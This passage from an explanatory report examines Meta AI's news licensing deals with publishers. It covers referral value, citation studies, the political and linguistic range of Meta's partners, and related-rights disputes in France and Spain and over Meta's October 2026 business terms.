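If only El País has a story, however, and Meta AI can read it only because of the licence, then the deal lets Meta AI give an answer that competes with the article. A licence also improves accuracy most for exclusive stories like this, so the articles most useful to Meta may be the ones that lose a partner the most visits.

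### What is a visit worth to a newspaper with a paywall?

A newspaper with a paywall can do well from a few visits if the visitors subscribe, while one that relies mainly on advertising needs many. Le Monde has nearly 600,000 digital subscribers and earns more from subscriptions than from advertising, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Search Engine Journal reports that Dreyfus has said visitors from ChatGPT subscribe at 26 times the rate of those from Facebook and 260 times the rate of those from Discover, Google's mobile news feed.

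By that measure, 1,000 visitors from ChatGPT produce as many subscriptions as 26,000 from Facebook. But Dreyfus gave no visitor numbers or actual conversion rates, so it is unclear whether Le Monde gained dozens or thousands of subscribers this way. People who click through from ChatGPT may also be unusually keen readers who would have subscribed anyway.

His figures may not apply to Meta AI, although Le Monde is one of Meta's partners. People who follow links inside Meta's apps could behave more like visitors from Facebook than visitors from ChatGPT. In the calculation above, the 13,300 visits would be worth $665 if nobody subscribed and $7,315 if one visitor in 200 did.

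The Reuters Institute's findings suggest that many chatbot users follow links to check an answer, but visitors without a subscription cannot do this if the relevant passage of a Süddeutsche Zeitung article is behind the paywall. Few people are likely to subscribe just to confirm one sentence. Existing subscribers can check the answer, which may give them a reason to keep paying, but they bring the newspaper no new subscription income.

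Advertising may become a little more valuable as visits become scarcer. VideoWeek (2026) quotes an executive at People Inc. saying that advertisers are paying a growing premium because there is less high-quality content on the web. Digiday's *Media Briefing* reports that the company's display advertising revenue fell by only 1% in the first quarter of 2026, to $150.5 million, despite weaker traffic from Google. Higher prices would increase what publishers earn from each Meta AI visit, but a few thousand visits would still not bring in substantial income.

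### A mention without a click

Most people who see a newspaper's name in an answer will not visit its site. Ezra Eeman, who heads work on AI in media at WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, argues that citations still build recognition and strengthen a publisher's position in negotiations. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes his imagined pitch to an AI company: "We are in 80% of answers. We’re always there. You need us."

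Appearing often in Meta AI's answers could plausibly help a publisher in negotiations if its reporting is hard to replace. If Meta AI could easily cite another newspaper instead, frequent appearances would not show that Meta needed the publisher. The publisher also has to know how often it appears, which is hard to measure with test questions because the same question can produce different answers and citations.

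Some technology companies have begun to provide click and mention counts. *Businesses gain ChatGPT click and mention counts in OpenAI's Business Hub* (Rijo, 2026) shows a display with 690 mentions and 24 clicks over 28 days, without the questions that led to them. In this one example, there was about one click for every 29 mentions. No such figures are public for Meta AI.

Recognition of a publisher's name is harder to value. A young reader who often gets answers crediting El País may come to trust the paper and subscribe years later, or she may never look at the credit and remember only that the answer came from Meta AI. Neither Eeman's argument nor the new click counts show which is more common, because nobody has followed readers from a mention to a later visit.

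A mention can also harm a publisher, as Meta AI's false attribution to Le Point could have done. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots, so many of them may see no need to check the source. A partner's name can make an answer more convincing whether or not it is correct, and readers who never click the link are the least likely to discover an error.

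## Do the partners offer a wide variety of viewpoints?

Meta is known to have agreements with 14 publishers for its AI products, from Reuters in October 2024 to Condé Nast in November 2026. The partners range from centre-left European newspapers to an American television channel that strongly supports Donald Trump. But ten of the 14 publish mainly in English, and Meta has named only one partner in Spain and one in Germany.

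The political labels in the table are rough. Each one is the usual description of a group's best-known news titles, and a label that fits a newspaper's opinion pages may not fit its reporting.

| Partner | Made public | Country | Main language | Type | Usual political description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | October 2024 | United Kingdom | English | News agency | Non-partisan |
| CNN | December 2025 | United States | English | Television news | Centre-left |
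| Fox News and Fox Sports | December 2025 | United States | English | Television | Conservative |
| Le Monde Group | December 2025 | France | French | National daily, magazines | Centre-left |
| People Inc. | December 2025 | United States | English | Magazines | Mostly non-political |
| USA TODAY and its network | December 2025 | United States | English | National and local newspapers | Centrist |
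| The Daily Caller | December 2025 | United States | English | News site | Conservative |
| The Washington Examiner | December 2025 | United States | English | News site, magazine | Conservative |
| Le Figaro | March 2026 | France | French | National daily | Centre-right |
| Prisa | March 2026 | Spain | Spanish | Newspapers, radio | Centre-left |
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | March 2026 | Germany | German | National daily | Centre-left |
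| News Corp | March 2026 | United States, United Kingdom | English | Newspapers | Centre-right to conservative |
| Newsmax | July 2026 | United States | English | Television, news site | Conservative, pro-Trump |
| Condé Nast | November 2026 | United States | English | Magazines | Liberal (The New Yorker), otherwise mostly non-political |

Published totals differ because people count different things. Davies counts seven deals in December 2025, which matches the table if the two Fox brands share one deal. FT Strategies lists eight Meta relationships, but it counts individual outlets, so it lists El País instead of Prisa. It also leaves out several partners, including News Corp and People Inc. A count of every title would be far higher, since USA TODAY's network and People Inc. each own dozens.

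The two newest partners, Newsmax and Condé Nast, are American. Meta can use Newsmax's current and archived articles to answer searches on its apps and to train its "AI-powered search and discovery tools", according to MediaPost's *Meta Forges AI Content Deal With Newsmax* (2026). The table includes Condé Nast, which publishes Vogue, GQ, Wired and The New Yorker, based on Davies's report rather than an announcement by Meta. Its magazines add more on fashion, technology and culture than on politics.

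### What the March partners added

Before March 2026, Le Monde was the only one of Meta's eight partners that published mainly in a language other than English. The March announcement raised the number to four of 12 and added Spanish and German.

Le Figaro also widened the political range in France. It often disagrees with Le Monde about French politics, so Meta AI can now draw on a licensed newspaper from each side of the centre. Meta AI has no such pair in Spain or Germany, where El País and Süddeutsche Zeitung lean to the centre-left and Meta has not named a conservative newspaper as a partner. Prisa's other titles and its radio network add more journalists and subjects, but they have the same owner as El País.

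The American list, by contrast, leans right. Five of the nine partners are conservative or own well-known conservative titles: Fox, The Daily Caller, The Washington Examiner, News Corp and Newsmax. CNN and The New Yorker lean left, but no American partner is as far to the left as Newsmax is to the right.

Meta's choice of conservative outlets is a change from the first AI deals. Semafor's *AI companies freeze out partisan media* (2024) described OpenAI's deals as being with "establishment outlets", from centre-left to centre-right, and more ideological outlets on the American right as unlikely to get similar money. Meta has since signed three of them, counting The Washington Examiner. This gives its list a wider political range than OpenAI's had in 2024, but only on the right.

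### Countries and languages without a partner

Meta has not named a partner based in Italy, Poland, Portugal or the Netherlands, or anywhere in Latin America, Africa or Asia. News Corp's deal reportedly excludes its Australian newspapers. Prisa, a Spanish company with a large audience in Latin America, partly fills the gap there, but its coverage of Mexico or Colombia can't replace the viewpoints of a range of Mexican or Colombian newspapers.

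Other AI companies have signed publishers in a wider range of countries. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that OpenAI has signed India's two largest newspaper groups, in deals that could be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year. OpenAI also signed an agreement with the Brazilian newspaper Folha to settle a lawsuit between them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Who wins, who sues, who pays the price* reports that in October 2026 Google expanded a pilot programme that pays for content, signing more than 400 publications worldwide.

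Cost does not seem to be what keeps Meta from a wider list of partners. The two Indian deals would together cost about $8 million a year, less than a sixth of the most that Meta reportedly pays News Corp.

In Europe, Meta's approach looks more like OpenAI's than Google's. In a Reuters Institute interview about AI licensing, Chinnappa said that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google signs a handful more. One publisher can supply the main national news in the right language, but it is a poor source of different viewpoints on that country's politics, because users get one newspaper's choice of what to cover and whom to quote.

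### Do deals change which outlets an assistant cites?

The closest test, by the British think tank the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), did not include Meta AI. In October and November 2025, IPPR put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and analysed more than 2,500 links in the answers. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the questions, which covered topics including politics, sport and celebrities. Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the questions.

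Each tool relied heavily on one outlet. The first column below shows the share of answers that used the tool's top news source, from IPPR's *Revealed* (2026). The second shows that source's share of all links to news publishers, from Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026). The second share is lower because many answers cite several publishers.

| Tool | Top news source | Share of answers | Share of publisher links |
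|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 58% | 27% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 53% | 37% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% |

ChatGPT cited The Telegraph in 4% of its answers, GB News in 3%, The Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none. All four are on the right, so a British user who relied on ChatGPT would have seen little of the country's conservative press.

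The Guardian has a licensing deal with OpenAI. IPPR names such deals as one reason AI tools favour some outlets, but its results do not show how large the effect is. Gemini gave The Guardian a bigger share of its links than ChatGPT did, yet FT Strategies lists only one agreement between The Guardian and Google, for News Showcase, a separate product. The Guardian's website also has no paywall, which makes it easy for any search tool to read.

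A deal also did not guarantee that ChatGPT would cite an outlet. The Sun appeared in only 1% of answers, even though its owner, News Corp, is one of OpenAI's largest news partners. The Independent was ChatGPT's third most-used news source, although FT Strategies lists no agreement between it and OpenAI.

Blocking crawlers had a clearer effect. The BBC is Britain's most popular news source, but it blocks AI companies' crawlers, and neither ChatGPT nor Gemini cited it. Perplexity cited the BBC more than any other outlet despite the block. Perplexity has said it respects robots.txt but works with outside crawlers, and that it has changed its agreements with them.

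One of the better arguments for Meta's deals is that a contract may be the only legitimate way to get an outlet's full reporting into an answer if the outlet blocks crawlers or keeps its articles behind a paywall. Süddeutsche Zeitung has a paywall, and FT Strategies lists no other AI deal for it, so Meta AI could include perspectives that rival assistants mostly miss. The advantage is smaller with Le Figaro, because Perplexity named it in 2025 as one of the first publishers in its Comet Plus subscription.

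IPPR's experiment was small, and IPPR warns that an assistant's choice of sources "can change overnight". The experiment also compared outlets at only one point in time. To measure a deal's effect, researchers would have to track an outlet before and after it signed and compare it with similar outlets that had not.

### Studies that include Meta AI

The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* records which sources ten assistants, including Meta AI, use when people ask about news and public affairs. For the Spanish edition, the center asked the free versions comparable questions in English and Spanish between April 2025 and March 2026. Meta named Prisa as a partner on 13 March, so nearly all the answers predate the deal and cannot show its effect. They could serve as a baseline for measuring whether Meta AI now cites Prisa's El País more often.

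The center's Romanian study also includes Meta AI and covers about 360,000 answers. *AI Information Map Romania Released* reports that no single outlet dominated. This doesn't necessarily contradict IPPR, because the Romanian figures combine ten assistants, and the center found that each drew on noticeably different sources. If one assistant relies on one newspaper and another relies on its rival, the combined figures will look varied even though people who use only one assistant see a narrow selection.

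None of these studies isolates the effect of a licence on Meta AI's choice of sources.

### Small and local publishers

An assistant's sources could become less varied if it favours its licensing partners, because AI companies mostly sign deals with large publishers. IPPR warns that smaller and local outlets, which are less likely to get deals, could be left out of answers if licensed publications become more prominent.

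According to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), well-known publishers negotiate directly with AI companies, and some others sell access through intermediaries such as TollBit. The article describes local newspapers, regional broadcasters, ethnic and indigenous media and publishers in languages other than English as "effectively absent" from this market. It also cites a European Parliament study, which found that voluntary, selective deals produce biased and incomplete collections of text.

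The table lists four Meta partners that publish in other languages, so "effectively absent" is too strong for them. The phrase fits small publishers much better. Ulrike Langer, an analyst of AI in journalism, says in The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* that the Meta–News Corp deal involves serious money, but there is little evidence that even industry-wide agreements bring smaller publishers meaningful revenue.

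Assistants may overlook local outlets for other reasons too. *Generative artificial intelligence and local media* compared five language models and found that they tended to favour national media even for questions about local or regional issues. The study attributes this to training text, search design and licensing agreements, but does not separate their effects. A large newspaper usually has more articles and more links from other sites, so even without a deal it could rank above a local paper.

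Meta's agreement with USA TODAY covers a network of local papers across the United States. Meta has no regional newspaper partner in Europe, although Süddeutsche Zeitung reports closely on Munich and Bavaria. Unlicensed local papers can still appear in Meta AI's answers because the assistant also searches the open web, but Meta doesn't pay them when they do.

A House of Lords committee warned in *The future of news* that some large publishers could become dependent on a few AI companies, which might then gain financial influence over them. If a newspaper relied on Meta's money, it might hesitate to criticise Meta, and readers would lose an independent view of one of the world's most powerful companies. There is no evidence that this has happened at any of the March partners, and the reported fee for News Corp is small compared with its revenue.

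### A varied list and a varied answer

Meta AI may have many partners but cite them unevenly. One way to measure this is the "effective number" of sources, which political scientists use for parties in a parliament. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each source's share of the citations. If Meta AI cited its 14 partners equally often, the effective number would be 14. If one partner received 34% of the citations, the average for the top source in IPPR's study, and the other 13 shared the rest equally, it would fall to 6.7.

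Individual answers can be one-sided even when the effective number is high. Suppose Meta AI answers 1,000 questions about a French pension reform. It could cite only Le Monde in 500 answers and only Le Figaro in the other 500, or it could cite both newspapers in every answer. The effective number is two either way, but each user sees both newspapers' reporting only in the second case.

Meta's promise to tailor content to users' interests makes the first case more likely, because the software might keep choosing Le Figaro for someone who preferred it. IPPR turned personalisation off for its test, so the test could not have detected this.

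The usual way of ranking articles does not help either. A program that looks for the passages closest in meaning to the question may pick three that make the same point. A long-established remedy, called maximal marginal relevance, takes the best match first and then marks down passages that resemble those already chosen. The score for each remaining passage is

λ × (similarity to the question) − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the closest chosen passage),

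where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much relevance counts.

Suppose the software has chosen a Le Monde passage about the reform. A second Le Monde passage has a similarity of 0.88 to the question and 0.95 to the first passage. For a Le Figaro passage, the similarities are 0.80 and 0.60. With λ at 0.7, the second Le Monde passage scores 0.33 and the Le Figaro passage scores 0.38, so Le Figaro gets the next place. With λ at 0.9, the Le Monde passage scores higher, 0.70 to 0.66. A small change in a setting that users can't see therefore determines whether the second newspaper appears.

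This method compares the meaning of passages but does not measure political viewpoint. Two articles that reach opposite conclusions about the reform can use many of the same words, so the software might treat the second as a repeat. Meta has not disclosed whether it uses this method or any other to vary the sources within an answer.

More variety is not always better. *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (Euronews, September 2026) reported on a test by the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF). Including a sanctioned state broadcaster in an answer about the war in Ukraine adds a viewpoint, but it can also make a false claim look like one side of a genuine disagreement. An assistant should present competing opinions on whether France should raise its pension age, but if the question is who shelled a building, it needs the best evidence,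 even if that all comes from one newspaper.

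## How do the partnerships fit with Meta's disputes with publishers?

Meta has signed deals with selected publishers for its AI assistant while disputing what it owes publishers as a group. When it named Le Figaro as a partner in March 2026, it had gone more than a year without paying the members of two large French publishers' associations for showing their articles on its services. Prisa joined less than four months after a Madrid court ordered Meta to pay Spanish media companies €479 million. In October 2026, Meta published new business terms that many publishers interpreted as giving it a free licence to copy their websites.

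### What related rights cover

Press publishers and news agencies hold related rights in addition to the copyright in each article. Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets publishers authorise or forbid online platforms' reuse of their content. France adopted its version in July 2019. The Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, explains in *The Autorité imposes interim measures and orders Meta to negotiate* (2026) that this version covers the extracts, photographs, infographics and videos that platforms display.

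French law bases the payment on the direct and indirect revenue a platform earns from using the publications. If that revenue can't be calculated, the two sides can agree on a flat sum. They must consider what the publisher invests, how much it contributes to political and general news, and how heavily the platform uses its content. The platform must also give publishers the information they need to judge an offer.

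The right has limits that matter for an AI assistant. Platforms may link to an article for free. They may also use single words and very short extracts, unless these replace the article or save readers the trouble of opening it. The right expires two years after the end of the year in which the article is first used.

Meta AI therefore needs no permission under this law for a bare link to Le Figaro. A summary so complete that nobody opens the article causes the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent, but it may not legally count as a reproduction if the model has reworded everything. A Hungarian court has asked the EU Court of Justice how Article 15 applies to chatbots. The two-year limit also suggests that related rights give publishers little control over the use of old archives for training, although copyright may still protect those archives.

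On 12 May 2026 the Court of Justice ruled in a case that Meta had brought against Italy's communications regulator. Apig, one of the French bodies in dispute with Meta, welcomed the ruling in a press release, *Droits voisins* (2026). Apig reads the ruling as allowing publishers to claim fair payment when they authorise a platform to use their publications, and allowing member states to set rules for determining the amount. The Court also accepted that only the platforms know what the use of press content is worth to them, which helped the French publishers two months later.

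### Two French agreements run out

The Alliance de la presse d'information générale (APIG), which represents more than 300 French newspapers, signed a framework agreement with Meta in December 2021, and its members then signed individual licences. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 26-MC-01 du 8 juillet 2026* (2026) describes two types of licence. Under one, Meta paid to use articles on its existing services. The other covered the News Tab, also called Facebook News, and provided most of the money. Meta closed the tab in France in December 2023.

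The Société des droits voisins de la presse (DVP) is a non-profit society that collects payments for 309 publishers and 60 news agencies. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 26-MC-02 du 8 juillet 2026* (2026), DVP reached its first agreement with Meta in June 2024, after more than two years and nine offers from the company. The agreement set a lump sum for October 2019 to the end of 2024, but the two sides never agreed on how to calculate it.

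Meta has paid DVP's members nothing for related rights since 1 January 2025, and has paid APIG's members nothing since 1 February 2025. It had offered both bodies a three-month extension. APIG refused partly because the offer left out the Facebook News money, and DVP refused because it did not want another short flat-rate deal. Both complained to the competition authority in 2025.

Le Figaro probably belongs to APIG, which represents the national dailies among others, but the authority did not list APIG's members. It named Le Point, the magazine group Prisma Media and Agence France-Presse, but not Le Figaro, as members of DVP. If Le Figaro is in APIG and has no separate agreement on related rights, Meta has a contract for the paper's articles in Meta AI but none for those on Facebook.

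### How Meta put a price on news

Meta based its first offers in the new talks on an experiment. For two weeks in the second half of 2024, it replaced the enriched news links that a sample of French Facebook users saw with plain blue links. It then compared how often these people and other users opened Facebook, and calculated the offer to APIG in four steps:

1. It multiplied the fall in visits by Facebook's French revenue for 2024.
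2. It kept only the part it attributed to news links posted by ordinary users, leaving out those posted by publishers.
3. It took the share belonging to APIG's members.
4. It applied a multiplier that it called a good-faith adjustment, and a bonus for political and general news.

The real figures are confidential, but invented ones show how much the second step matters. If visits fell by 1% and Facebook earned €1 billion in France, news links would be worth €10 million. If ordinary users posted 40% of them and APIG's members accounted for half, the base for the offer would be €2 million. Counting the publishers' own posts as well would raise it to €5 million.

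Meta says it left those posts out because publishers accept Facebook's terms of service, which give it a free licence to whatever they post. It also argues that its other services show news only as plain links, which the law exempts. If Meta is right, it makes some sense that the experiment measures only what the enriched format adds, and not what Facebook would lose without any news.

Meta's first offer to APIG was 70–80% below the total under the old agreement, and about half of what the licence for existing services alone had paid. Its latest offer returned to the level of that licence. The Autorité de la concurrence objected more to what Meta withheld than to the experiment itself. APIG could check the arithmetic but not the assumptions, because Meta had not explained how it chose the sample, the length of the test or the multiplier. APIG also waited more than nine months for Meta's French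 revenue figures, and then received only ranges.

### The orders of 8 July 2026

The authority provisionally found that Meta probably dominates the European market for personal social networks, where Facebook and Instagram had 65–75% of the audience. It also found that Meta may have abused this position by imposing unfair conditions and getting around the law on related rights. Pending a full decision, it ordered Meta to:

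- negotiate in good faith with APIG and DVP over all its services that reuse protected content, with any agreement reaching back to early 2025;
- hand over revenue figures and two years of monthly data on the use of members' content, within 15 days;
- avoid making the display of members' content worse during the talks;
- report to the authority every month.

The authority did not order Meta to pay anything. APIG had asked for the old payments to continue, and DVP had asked for a provisional sum, but the authority said it could not set the price for the parties. It also refused to impose a three-month deadline, because it has no power to make the two sides agree.

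Meta called this an ordinary commercial dispute and pointed out that it had raised its offers. It also argued that its conduct could not seriously harm publishers because it sends them few visitors. The authority concluded instead that publishers need payment more if readers stay on Facebook, because they cannot earn advertising income from those readers on their own sites.

Italy's regulator uses the same idea. Its method starts with the platform's advertising revenue and subtracts what the publisher earns from visits the platform sends. If Meta earned €1 million from a newspaper's content and the newspaper earned €100,000 from those visits, the starting point would be €900,000. With no visits, it would be the full €1 million. If the method were applied to an AI assistant, low click rates would strengthen a publisher's claim to a fee, but neither regulator has applied it to Meta AI.

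A court has upheld the orders. Gide (2026), the law firm that represents DVP, announced the decision on 29 October. A day later, Cedar News' *Droits voisins* (2026) reported that the courts were obliging Meta to negotiate with the French press. The court was presumably the Paris Court of Appeal, which upheld similar orders against Google in 2020.

A bill before the French parliament would go further than the authority could. It would let Arcom, the media regulator, demand information from platforms and set the payment itself if talks fail. The National Assembly adopted it unanimously in November, according to The Media Leader FR's *Droits voisins, l'Assemblée renforce les pouvoirs de l'Arcom* (2026). The power to set payment would fill the largest gap in the July orders, since Meta can currently negotiate in good faith for a long time without paying.

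### Does the French case reach Meta AI?

The authority mentioned Meta AI only as background, listing it among Meta's news-related services and naming several partners, including Le Figaro and Le Monde. It did not rule on AI, and it did not examine what Meta pays these partners or whether the assistant's answers use related rights.

Its orders are nevertheless broad. The duty to negotiate covers every Meta service that reuses protected content, and the display rule covers all of Meta's online services. If Meta AI's answers reproduce members' articles, APIG and DVP could reasonably argue that the talks must cover those answers. Meta could reply that the answers contain only new wording and free links. This reading is an inference from the text of the orders, and a court may disagree.

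In the summary of each decision, the authority also wrote that the talks should be neutral towards Meta's other commercial relations with publishers. This would presumably stop Meta from offering a newspaper a better AI contract in return for accepting less for related rights, or from threatening to end an existing one. But the authority says its summaries are for information only, and the orders themselves do not include this principle. Meta's duty to negotiate in good faith might forbid such a trade anyway, though the authority has not said so.

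### The Spanish judgment

The Spanish case is about advertising and personal data, not related rights or AI. In November 2025 a commercial court in Madrid ordered Meta to pay €479 million to 87 Spanish publishers and news agencies that had sued through their trade association, AMI. Press reports of the claim in December 2023 listed Prisa among the claimants.

The court relied on Spain's law against unfair competition. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, Meta stopped asking users to consent to advertising based on their behaviour. It argued instead that it needed their data to fulfil its contract with them. It returned to consent in August 2023, after regulators rejected that argument. The court held that Meta had broken the GDPR between those dates and so gained an unlawful advantage over newspapers selling advertising to the same companies.

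The court estimated that Meta had earned more than €5.2 billion from online advertising in Spain in those five years. The award is about 9% of that and reflects what the claimants might have earned if Meta had followed the rules.

Meta said it would appeal, so the award was not final when Meta signed with Prisa in March 2026. It is unclear whether an appeal court has since changed the award. There is no evidence that the Meta AI deal settled Prisa's part of the claim, which concerns past advertising, while the deal covers the use of articles in future answers. The deal shows that both companies saw something to gain from it, but not that relations between them had improved.

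### The business terms of October 2026

The dispute over Meta's business terms involved publishers far beyond France and Spain. On 15 October 2026, Nieman Lab, a Harvard University site about journalism, reported on new terms for business accounts on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads. The terms would let Meta use automated software to "index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve, or crawl" websites associated with an account. Meta would not have paid for the content, according to *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (Ortutay and Ciobanu, 2026).

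Almost every newspaper has a Facebook page, so the terms could have covered almost every newspaper's website. Three legal experts reviewed the terms for Nieman Lab, which concluded that Meta could use the wording to argue that it is allowed to copy news sites and train AI products on them.

The next day Meta removed the word "train" and limited the stated purpose to "advertising and business products", according to *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback* (Guaglione, 2026). Publishers were not satisfied. Meta AI might count as a business product, and permission to collect and analyse text can be very broad even without mentioning training.

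Publishers' associations around the world sent letters of protest on 22 October. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 publishers, asked Zuckerberg to withdraw the terms. It argued that its members would have to choose between giving Meta their content for free and losing their audience on its platforms. Meta then moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November to allow more time for explanation.

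A court and a regulator acted before Meta could use that time. On 28 October a Norwegian court suspended the terms at the request of 180 media companies until it could assess whether they were legal. Two days later Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into whether Meta was imposing unfair trading conditions. On 5 November, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reported that Meta had put off the changes indefinitely to "take our time to get this right". Meta had set no new date by 8 November, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Pauses Proposed Terms for Websites Linked to Facebook Pages* (2026).

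Meta maintained that the terms would not change how it crawls the web. Its spokesman Andy Stone wrote that the update was "not about scraping news sites" and that the company wanted accurate information about products for sale on other websites, to use in advertising and recommendations. Meta also said publishers could still state their preferences in robots.txt.

Meta and the legal experts may both be right, because Stone described what Meta does and intends to do, while the experts described what the contract would permit. A company can gain a legal defence for using what its crawlers collect without changing the crawlers. The permission matters more to publishers, since Meta can change its intentions without asking them.

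Meta already has some of that permission. The advertising terms still in force let it crawl advertisers' sites, including for training, according to Southern's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026). A newspaper that buys Facebook advertisements to sell subscriptions may therefore have agreed to this crawling without noticing. That supports Meta's claim that its practice would not change, but it will do little to reassure publishers.

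The terms also resemble Meta's position in France, where it treats a publisher's acceptance of Facebook's standard terms as a free licence. The Autorité de la concurrence found that this could make the law on related rights much less effective, and cited a 2025 Paris Court of Appeal judgment against X, formerly Twitter, on the same point. If Meta revives its business terms, publishers in France are likely to use that reasoning against those terms.

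The terms could have affected the price of renewing the four March partnerships. A publisher has less to sell if Meta already has permission to use whatever its crawlers can reach. It could still sell paywalled articles and a fast feed of corrections, so Süddeutsche Zeitung would probably lose less than a newspaper with a free website.

### Do individual deals weaken collective bargaining?

The Decoder argues that Meta's deals with a few publishers could make it harder for publishers to bargain together. The deals could also help publishers without one by showing that Meta will pay for journalism and that the two sides can agree on a price. The French and Spanish cases do not settle the question, and much of what follows is therefore inference.

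The case for the first view depends on how easily one newspaper can replace another. Suppose three French dailies cover much the same news. The table uses invented figures to show what their articles are worth to Meta AI.

| Newspapers signed | Total value to Meta | Added by the latest one |
|---|---|---|
| One | €6 million | €6 million |
| Two | €8 million | €2 million |
| Three | €9 million | €1 million |

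The three newspapers can ask for up to €9 million, or €3 million each, if they negotiate and can refuse as a group. If they negotiate separately, Meta can tell each one that it already has the other two and that a third is worth only €1 million. The first to sign might get more than €3 million, so every newspaper has a reason to sign without the others. Once Meta has paid for one, the other two are worth at most €3 million between them.

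This doesn't happen if each newspaper has stories that no other outlet can supply. Three newspapers that each added €3 million would lose nothing by negotiating alone. Real newspapers are partly replaceable, since general news is easier to replace than local reporting and investigations.

The history of Facebook News is the best evidence for the first view. Most of the money in APIG's 2021 agreement depended on a product that Meta was free to close. Meta closed it and then used the closure to justify a much lower offer. The authority suspects that the way Meta divided the money between the licences may have been part of an abuse, and will examine this in its full decision. Money for Meta AI could also disappear if Meta closed that product, whereas Meta owes payment for related rights for as long as it uses the content.

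In support of the second view, the deals weaken one of Meta's arguments. In its earlier talks with DVP, Meta said that none of its revenue came directly from news and that it could not put a value on a particular publisher's links. It has since put a price on News Corp's articles. Meta can fairly answer that a feed for an assistant is a different product from a link on Facebook, but it can no longer easily suggest that it can't measure the value of news.

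APIG could not use News Corp's reported fee to work out what an extract from a French regional daily is worth on Facebook, because the fee covers AI training as well as Meta AI's answers. Le Figaro's terms would be a better guide, but they have not been disclosed.

Individual deals and collective bargaining can also coexist. APIG negotiated the 2021 framework for its members, who then signed their own licences, and Le Figaro can sell articles to Meta AI without giving up its claim to related rights. The deal could still give Le Figaro less reason to fight Meta, which is a greater risk than its leaving the collective effort. A newspaper with a valuable AI contract may hesitate to support a complaint against the company that pays it, even if nobody threatens it. There is no sign that this has happened. APIG continued its case after Meta had signed Le Monde and Le Figaro, and won its orders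 four months after the second deal.

The deals seem more likely to weaken publishers' collective position than to strengthen it, mainly because Meta chooses its partners and keeps the terms private. The protests over the business terms are evidence that publishers can still act together when Meta treats them all alike, but organising them is harder when Meta pays a few and makes no offer to the rest.
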